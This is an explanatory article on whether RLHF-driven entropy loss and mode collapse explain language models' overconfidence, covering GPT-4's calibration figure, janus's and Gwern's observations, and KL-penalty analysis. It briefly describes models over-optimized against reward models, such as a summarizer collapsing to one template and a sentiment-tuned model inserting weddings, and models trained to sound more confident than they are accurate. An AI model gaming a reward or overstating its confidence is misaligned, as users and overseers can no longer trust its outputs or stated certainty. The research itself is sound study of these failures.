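# Mode collapse and entropy loss as explanations of miscalibration after RLHF

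## RLHF, calibration and the finding to be explained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers adopted it in the early 2020s to turn raw text predictors into assistants. Language models are often well calibrated before RLHF, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. After RLHF, models often lose much of this calibration, usually by becoming overconfident. A common suspicion is that the training narrows the model's spread of possible outputs, which researchers call entropy loss or mode collapse, and that the model's probabilities then stop matching how often it is right.

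### From text prediction to RLHF

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across the outputs, and a lower one concentrates it on the most likely ones. Dividing the scores by $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures the spread in bits. It is zero when one output has all the probability and two bits when four outputs share it equally.

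A base model is trained only to predict text. For each token of a real document, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a confident miss produces a large loss. This log loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result restated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition for language models. If a model puts 70% on its favoured answer across some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its loss by lowering the 70%, and a long training run should find such an easy improvement. The paper proves that perfect calibration is equivalent to the absence of improvements of this kind. It is an assumption that pretraining finds them, though the paper's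 measurements on base models support it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that miscalibration should be small after pretraining.

Log loss alone does not guarantee calibration. Guo and colleagues found that large image classifiers trained with it were badly overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the loss just by raising its confidence.

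RLHF changes the objective in stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers that contractors wrote, on about 13,000 prompts. The loss is still log loss, on different text. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. In the last stage the SFT model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. For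 an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, PPO tries to maximize the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, here the SFT model. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had used the same penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its start. Ouyang and colleagues wanted it to limit over-optimization, where answers gain score without getting better. Any protection for calibration is a by-product.

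The score depends on the answer the model sampled, not on the probability the model gave it. In plain RLHF, therefore, only the KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to those learned with log loss. OpenAI's final InstructGPT models were also trained on some ordinary text prediction, to avoid doing worse on standard benchmarks. Many newer models use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its ideal solution is the same as that of RLHF with a KL penalty, namely the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward.

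### Measuring calibration

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every value $p$, the answers that it holds with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. No finite test can check every value. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, in which a calibrated model follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

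$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A poorly calibrated model can still have a useful AUROC. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which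 ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its probabilities of success were poorly calibrated but ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714.

### Three quantities called confidence

"Confidence" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

Token probability is the probability that the softmax assigns to a token, such as the letter A, B, C or D on a multiple-choice question. Sample agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, regardless of wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. For a one-token answer at temperature 1, these two measures match apart from sampling noise. For a long answer they can differ widely, because the same answer can be phrased in many ways and the model may reason at length before giving it. Stated confidence is what the model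 writes when asked how sure it is, and training can shape it like any other generated text.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compared several confidence measures on scientific and mathematical questions, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. In many instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities were concentrated on a single option. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and did not correlate with accuracy. Only sample agreement was well calibrated.

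Other results on sample agreement are less reassuring. Nakkiran and colleagues tested more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, and found many post-trained models overconfident by this measure too. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that post-trained models had answered wrongly with a probability of 0.95 or more, and sampled each ten times at temperature 0.7, which itself favours repetition. In 68.4% of cases the model kept producing the same false name. The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. A narrowed model's answers vary little when it is asked for an obscure fact, while long chains of reasoning can go wrong in different ways and end in different answers. This can't explain all of it, since Nakkiran and colleagues also saw overconfidence on competition mathematics with reasoning.

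Stated confidence also has a mixed record. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers fitted a temperature to the latter. This result is hard to reconcile with what Müller and colleagues found in newer open-weight models, and it is a reason to check which quantity the researchers measured in any claim about "confidence after RLHF".

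### The GPT-4 calibration figure

The debate started with a finding about token probability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's curve follows the diagonal closely, and its ECE is 0.007. The post-trained model, which the figure labels "ppo", has an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as high. OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options, including the ones the model did not choose.

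The figure does not show why calibration fell. OpenAI wrote only that post-training reduced it, and withheld the details of the training method. Comparing the base model with the finished one cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of reinforcement learning, or the effect of a general narrowing of the distribution from that of a reward for sounding sure. OpenAI also reported that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams it tried. Those exams are not the MMLU subset, but if the same was true there, post-training changed the model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

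*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had reported the effect earlier, in a quick experiment on an RLHF model whose probabilities looked very miscalibrated. A single sampling temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the model's calibration on several separate tests. The paper also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

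Post-training still harms calibration in recent open-weight models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the same kind of measurement as OpenAI, including all four options, on six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. ECE rose in every pair. The smallest increase was in Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.080, and the largest was in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.384. These figures come from giving both models in each pair the same plain prompts. ECE was even higher with the chat format that users encounter. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points.

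Some models are exceptions. Müller and colleagues found that Mistral's instruction-tuned models mostly avoided this concentration of probability, and that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out after long reasoning that compared several options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured Qwen3's probabilities without such reasoning, which may be why their Qwen3 results look worse. There is little public evidence on the leading closed models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none.

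### When a narrower distribution is a miscalibrated one

A small example shows how entropy loss could produce the GPT-4 result. A model answers a set of four-option questions, and on each it gives the options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its top option is right 60% of the time, so it is calibrated there; let the other options also be right as often as their probabilities imply. Now suppose that training raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales:

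$$\frac{0.6^{2.5}}{0.6^{2.5} + 0.2^{2.5} + 2 \times 0.1^{2.5}} = \frac{0.279}{0.303} \approx 0.92$$

The probabilities of the other options fall to about 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, and entropy drops from 1.57 bits to 0.49. The ranking of the options has not changed, so the top option is still right 60% of the time, and confidence exceeds accuracy by 32 points. The ECE is 0.16, half of that gap, when calculated over all four options as OpenAI did. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, its ECE of 0.074 would mean roughly 15 points of overconfidence in its top answers.

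For one-token answers, sampling at temperature 2.5 undoes the change exactly, because it raises each probability to the power $1/2.5$. The change therefore rescaled the probabilities without losing information. The reversal is not exact for long answers, because adjusting each token's distribution is not the same as adjusting the distribution over whole answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar real case. Qwen3-8B scored about the same on MMLU before and after post-training, 83.2% and 82.8%, while its ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.136. A fitted temperature reduced the ECE to 0.027.

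The example also suggests why training might sharpen the distribution. If the model samples its answer instead of always choosing the top option, it is correct 42% of the time with the original distribution and 57% with the sharpened one. A grader who sees one answer per question would record an improvement, even though the model has learned nothing new about the questions.

But entropy loss does not always mean miscalibration. If the model also learns enough that its top option is right 92% of the time, entropy falls just as far, but the new confidence is accurate. Miscalibration depends on whether confidence rises more than accuracy does. *Calibration without Ground Truth* reports that Llama 3.1 8B gained seven points of accuracy while its ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.210, so its confidence rose much more than its accuracy. Falling accuracy can also make a model overconfident, even if its confidence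 does not rise. On the factual questions of Huang and colleagues, Mistral-Nemo's ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264 while its accuracy fell by ten points, so a good part of the error came from lost accuracy rather than sharpening.

If a user asks for a name for a cat, a base model may spread its probability over hundreds of names, while a post-trained model may put 92% on "Luna". This is a loss of variety, which the pseudonymous writer janus made widely known in a 2022 post on mode collapse. It is not miscalibration, because "Luna" is neither correct nor incorrect, so there is no accuracy to compare with the 92%. Evidence that a model has become repetitive on open-ended prompts therefore does not show that it is overconfident about facts, which has to be measured separately.

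There are two main explanations for cases where a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy after RLHF. In the entropy-loss explanation, RLHF concentrates probability on the favoured answers faster than it improves their accuracy. In the reward explanation, reward models score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, so RLHF directly trains the model to be overconfident.

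## Observations of released models by janus, Gwern and their critics

The claim that RLHF causes mode collapse spread largely through people who used OpenAI's models heavily in 2022 and noticed how repetitive they were. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared two public OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. janus believed at the time that OpenAI had used RLHF for this tuning.

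### Bugs, random numbers and repeated endings

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model gave nearly identical answers, saying that the question has no one answer and that it is up to each person to decide. Many of the tokens had probabilities above 99%. Its answers to "Are AIs real?" followed the same template, while davinci's answers varied widely.

The example was less extreme than it looked. A reader later gave the model the question alone and found that only 36% of the probability led to the evasive template. Most of the rest led to a plain statement that bugs are real. But the wording hardly varied within each kind of answer.

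janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Other wordings could change the favourite, often to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. Perhaps the model was only imitating a person, since people are bad at picking random numbers. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker merely reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number, and a commenter who repeated the test with a six-sided die saw it give the 6 a probability of more than 73%. The numbers became much more even when the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python. There text-davinci-002 did better than davinci.

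janus also found that the model could return to the same ending after part of its answer was changed. janus took an answer to the bugs question, generated at temperature 0 (where the model always picks the most likely token), altered part of it and let the model continue. One alteration added the claim that people believe in bugs only because they mistake shadows for substance. The continuation fit the new claim, then closed with exactly the same words as before. janus called such endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures. One alteration did lead to a different ending, and the model generated it with equal confidence.

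### Why janus thought it was more than a lower temperature

janus found that raising the temperature did not restore the variety, as it would have if training had only sharpened the distribution. At a temperature of 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the samples soon became incoherent, but they still followed the template up to the first nonsensical token.

A hypothetical case shows how both can happen. Suppose the favoured token has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.0099, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.0001. At temperature 1.4, the favoured token still has 91%. At 1.9, it has 39%, the nonsensical tokens have 51% and the sensible alternatives have 10%. No temperature gives the sensible alternatives more than about 11%. Sharpening alone could not produce this case, because some temperature would then restore the base model's varied and sensible text.

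Testing two temperatures doesn't rule out that one in between would have worked. The ranking of the numbers is better evidence. Changing the temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, yet text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's. janus thought OpenAI had probably started from a different base model, code-davinci-002, but saw the same mismatch with that model.

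This is compatible with the finding in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a single temperature adjustment largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration. RLHF could mostly sharpen the probabilities over a few given options and still change the ranking of the many possible continuations of an open-ended prompt.

### The correction

On 19 November 2022, less than two weeks after publishing the post, janus announced that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and dropped the words "due to RLHF" from the title. OpenAI then published a description of its models. It had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote and on model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI had used PPO to train the next model, text-davinci-003.

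The behaviour was real, but it was not evidence about RLHF. RLHF may still have influenced it indirectly. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and were already repetitive, SFT on their outputs would have reproduced the repetition. Keeping only the top-rated outputs also favours whatever raters like best, much as training on a reward does.

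Two other cases in the post did involve training against a reward, but the training went too far. OpenAI had once optimized a summarizer so hard against a reward model that every summary followed one template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, described the other case. A team there had accidentally over-optimized a model for positive sentiment, and it ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was continuing. At least once it ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one with a wedding in it. These cases show that over-optimizing a reward can collapse a model's output, but not how much an ordinary amount of RLHF does so. The wedding case is also an anecdote, and its reward was a sentiment score rather than human preferences.

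### Explanations from Christiano and Gwern

In a reply to the post, Christiano questioned whether the lost variety was a fault. If a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80%, the intended behaviour is to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in the rest. But Christiano doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to do this and expected it to say "Yes" every time. Christiano thought a user could then read the model's confidence from its token probabilities only with the base model. The GPT-4 calibration figure later showed much the same problem on multiple-choice questions.

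Christiano suspected that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to give the answer it would give at temperature 0, because that answer is the most likely to be right or reasonable. Scaling up all the raw scores would produce much of what janus saw. Christiano acknowledged that the real change was slightly subtler, since the tuned model avoided some of the faults of text generated at temperature 0. This simplest form of the entropy-loss explanation does not easily explain the reordered numbers, because scaling the scores would keep them in the same order.

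Christiano pointed to the form of the reward to explain the model's bias in choosing random numbers. "97" is a good reply to a request for a random number, and it scores the same however often the model gives it. Christiano wrote that a model might still eventually learn to randomize, but perhaps only with orders of magnitude more labels. This explains why RLHF would not correct a bias, but not where the bias comes from, because equal scores for all the numbers would in theory leave the base model's distribution unchanged.

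Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, noted that a base model learns from millions of authors. A prompt rarely shows which kind of author is writing, so much of the variety in the model's output reflects uncertainty about the author. In RLHF, every score comes from the same reward model, a blend of all the raters, so the model learns to write as one author and that uncertainty disappears. Uncertainty about chance events, such as a coin flip, should remain. That would explain the Python prompt, since Python's random numbers don't depend on who is typing. It doesn't explain the die prompts well, because rolling a fair die is also a chance event. Another commenter asked what conversational goal could make 97 the best random number, and preferred Christiano's explanation.

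Gwern's account suggests a remedy: attaching the rater's ID to each rating in training. If a hundred raters had each picked a random number, the model could memorize their picks. If it were then asked to answer as rater 101, it would have no pick to recall, and its answers should vary as much as the raters' did.

Gwern also discussed ChatGPT's poetry, which came in rhyming four-line stanzas almost whatever the instructions. Raters can judge rhyme much more easily than free verse, so rhyme probably scored well. Tokens also hide how words sound. Gwern inferred that the reward model could recognize only rhymes that the base model had memorized, and that the trained model kept to those because they were safe. The same reasoning covers jokes. Gwern cited an experiment by Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in which the same 25 jokes made up more than 90% of the 1,008 that ChatGPT produced. Standard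 RLHF scores each answer separately, with no bonus for variety, so a knock-knock joke that scores slightly better than the others is the best reply to every request for one.

In a separate note, *Generative AI mode collapse* (2022), Gwern adds that such training makes temperature useless "due to flattened logits", which hampers anyone who wants to sample many different attempts at a problem and keep the best. The phrase is confusing because logits are the raw scores $z_i$, and if they were flat, every token would be equally likely, which is the opposite of janus's 99%. Temperature has little effect in either case, though. Equal scores stay equal when divided by $T$, and if the top score leads the next by 14, the odds in its favour are about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1 and still 22,000 to one at 1.4. Gwern explains that the distribution is the same at all temperatures, so "flattened"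 probably describes the weak response to temperature and not the shape of the distribution.

### The reply from Conjecture

In March 2023 other researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not collapse to 97 on janus's prompt. On four prompts for random numbers, the base, SFT and RLHF models did not rank consistently by entropy. The researchers also revisited a story about a Google chatbot that hires a lawyer. text-davinci-002 had kept ending the story with the narrator's departure, and the base model davinci did the same in six of ten attempts at temperature 0.3. They argued that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy near the base model's, while SFT usually has no such penalty. That would make SFT the likelier cause of the collapse to 97.

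The evidence was thin, since two of the four prompts imitated a Python or command-line session, and janus had already found text-davinci-002 fairly even-handed with Python. The researchers had also first used davinci as the base model. They added code-davinci-002 after commenters told them that OpenAI had built both tuned models on it, but this changed the overall picture little. After the GPT-4 report came out, they acknowledged it as a case of RLHF lowering entropy.

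Gwern was unconvinced because he had found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, and he suspected that the measurement was at fault. Entropy over the next token can stay high while the meaning never changes. If a model has eight equally likely ways to word the same reply, the entropy is three bits over wordings and zero over meanings. Similarly, a model that ends every story with a wedding may still have many likely next tokens at each step. Gwern suggested comparing whole answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One of the Conjecture researchers had already tried that and given up because similar answers had very different embeddings.

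### Randomness and variety in newer models

Nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly how it had trained these models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) avoided this problem by comparing the open-weight Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it. They collected 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10 from each model. The base model's choices were fairly even, with a mild preference for 7. All the tuned versions favoured 7 much more strongly, and their distributions were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform on a chi-squared measure. Adjusting the temperature did not remove the difference. Unlike text-davinci-002, these models exaggerated a preference that the base model already had, as Christiano's explanation predicts. But adjusting the temperature should reverse a uniform scaling of the scores, so tuning seems to have done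 more than that.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the frequencies evened out. The tuned versions did this partly by avoiding repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeated numbers, while a random sequence of this kind most often contains three.

West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that had access to their probabilities and chose the best counter-move, so predictable play lost. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

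| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT alone reduced unpredictability somewhat, and the versions with preference training lost more, so both sides of the 2023 argument were partly right about this family. A small poetry contest also gave some support to Gwern's view of raters. Human judges found a base-model poem the most original on all four topics, but they never found one the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

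In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Average similarity between different models' answers was also high, from 0.71 to 0.82. One possible reason, given in Gwern's note, is that developers train new models on text from ChatGPT, and these models can pick up its habits without any RLHF of their own. Jiang and colleagues also mention synthetic data as a possible cause, but could not check it without the developers' training details.

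They also ran a test similar to janus's temperature test, sampling at temperature 2.0. To avoid incoherent text, they used min-p, which discards tokens that are very unlikely compared with the most likely one. Even at this temperature, 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8.

Researchers dispute how much of this is collapse. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that responded to one prompt with different ideas, they found that 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but there is no human baseline to compare it with. They also doubt that min-p increases variety.

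Schaeffer and colleagues then measured variety of meaning more directly. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors, meaning the number of equally common ones that would give the same entropy, was 1.86. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Prompting also reliably raised the variety of the answers, so the alternatives were evidently still available, as they had been when janus used the Python prompt.

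### Lost variety and calibration

Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists the GPT-4 calibration result among links about jokes, poems and prose style. Miscalibration and mode collapse may well share a cause, but most of the prompts above, such as the request for a cat's name, cannot test this because they have no right answer.

The die is an exception because a prompt in which someone reports a fair roll calls for a forecast, and the right probability for each face is one in six. A model that gives the 6 a probability of 73% is overconfident by 56 percentage points. For a random integer from 0 to 10, the right probability for each number is one in eleven, though a request to pick a number is not quite a request for a forecast. A model could get both of these chance probabilities wrong and still be well calibrated on questions of fact.

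"Are bugs real?" has a right answer, but a probability of 99% on a word in the middle of a sentence mostly reflects how predictable the phrasing is. Christiano gives a similar example, in which a model answers "Probably" with a token probability of 0.99 on questions where it is right 80% of the time. Its stated confidence is reasonable, and the 0.99 measures only how likely it is to choose that word. On a multiple-choice test, the model must name a letter and can't add "probably". If it has learned to always give its most likely answer, the probability of that letter will be close to 1 even when the answer has only an 80% chance of being right.

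## What the training objective predicts, and what the KL penalty can prevent

Suppose a model must answer many questions that it cannot tell apart, so it gives answer A the same probability $q$ every time. A is right for 70% of the questions, and answer B is right for the other 30%. Training on prediction and training on reward favour different values of $q$.

### Log loss and expected reward

In prediction training, A would be the correct continuation 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The average log loss in bits would be

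$$L(q) = -0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

The expected loss is 1 bit at $q=0.5$, falls to a minimum of 0.88 bits at $q=0.7$ and climbs to 2.0 bits at $q=0.99$. At 0.99 the loss is almost zero when A is right but 6.6 bits when B is right. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for models that learn to find paths through a graph. Supervised training reaches its optimum when the model's probability for each next step equals that step's frequency in the training data.

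Now suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which rises linearly with $q$, so the best value of $q$ is 1. A model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for one that answers A 70% of the time. Always answering A maximizes accuracy, but the model then has 100% confidence and only 70% accuracy.

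Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that if reward is all that counts, the best policy for a language model is to put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly and a thorough search through the possible answers. They note that people can use a full distribution to measure a model's uncertainty, and that collapse destroys this information.

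### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the optimum is no longer a single answer. Korbak and colleagues show that for a given prompt it is the distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is the coefficient of the penalty. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

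Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, gives a short derivation. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the divergence of the trained model $\pi$ from $\pi^*$ gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \log Z$$

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective divided by $-\beta$, plus a constant. Maximizing the objective therefore minimizes the divergence from $\pi^*$, which is zero only when the model equals $\pi^*$.

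Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ stands for the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior that RLHF approximates. In their view, this explains why models trained with the penalty keep much of their original fluency and variety.

Whether they also keep their calibration depends on $\beta$. In the example, the average rewards for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3. If the reference model is calibrated and gives A 70%, the optimal odds of A over B are $\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{0.4/\beta}$.

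| β | Factor multiplying the odds of A | Probability of A | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | almost 100% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 99.2% | 29.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 89.8% | 19.8 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 77.7% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 70.8% | 0.8 |

Every finite $\beta$ leaves some overconfidence. At $\beta=10$ it is less than a point, but the reward then hardly influences the model, which defeats the purpose of the training.

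In the Bayesian interpretation, the error is that the formula counts the same evidence twice. The reward reflects only the fact that A is right 70% of the time, which the reference model's 70% already includes. A small $\beta$ gives the repeated evidence a very large weight. If the reward carried new information about the question, the model would be right to update on it.

### Raters who disagree

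Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when the raters behind a reward model disagree. If 80% of them prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, the answers' scores differ by the log odds of the preference, $\log 4$, so the penalized optimum multiplies the reference odds by $4^{1/\beta}$. When the reference model gives both answers the same probability, $\beta=0.1$ produces odds of $4^{10}$, about a million to one. Researchers call this exaggeration of the raters' preference preference collapse. According to Slocum and colleagues, $\beta$ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

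By the same calculation, the 70/30 example gets worse if raters always recognize the right answer. They would prefer A in 70% of cases, which would put the two scores 0.85 apart instead of 0.4. At $\beta=0.1$ the reward would multiply the odds by $(7/3)^{10}$, the reference model would contribute another factor of 7/3, and A would end up with 99.99% instead of 99.2%. The size of the shift depends on the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so the same $\beta$ can be a strong penalty with one reward and a weak one with another.

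Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself for the loss of variety, which seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues. Their argument rests on splitting the penalty into two terms:

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\, H(\pi)$$

The penalty subtracts $H(\pi)$, the entropy of the trained model, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more answers. $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model often gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. Because one coefficient controls both terms, a developer cannot increase the reward for spread without also pulling the model harder towards the answers that are most probable under the reference model.

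The two papers are less opposed than they look. Raising $\beta$ always moves the optimum closer to the reference model, and removing the penalty would make the collapse complete. Slocum and colleagues object specifically to small values of $\beta$ and to tying the two terms together.

Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term its own coefficient $\alpha$. The optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp(r(y)/\alpha)$, and at $\alpha=1$ the training no longer magnifies the raters' odds. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, A would get 71.7% in the 70/30 example. But this good result depends on the raters. If 90% of them preferred A because it sounded better, the model would give A about 91%, regardless of how often A was right.

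In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, because quality fell when the entropy term was too strong. They suggest that some sharpening is useful when raters disagree because of mistakes, since it averages out their errors much as a majority vote does. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and much of that disagreement was probably noise.

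The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens, so it preserves the ranking of the answers. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept using the same name. Sampling at temperature 1.4 gave more variety but also many non-words. Their method at $\alpha/\beta=2$ gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage to the text.

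### Small reward differences and equal rewards

For any two answers, the constant $Z$ cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to write the optimal log odds as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The odds between two answers thus grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely under the reference model. Answers with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

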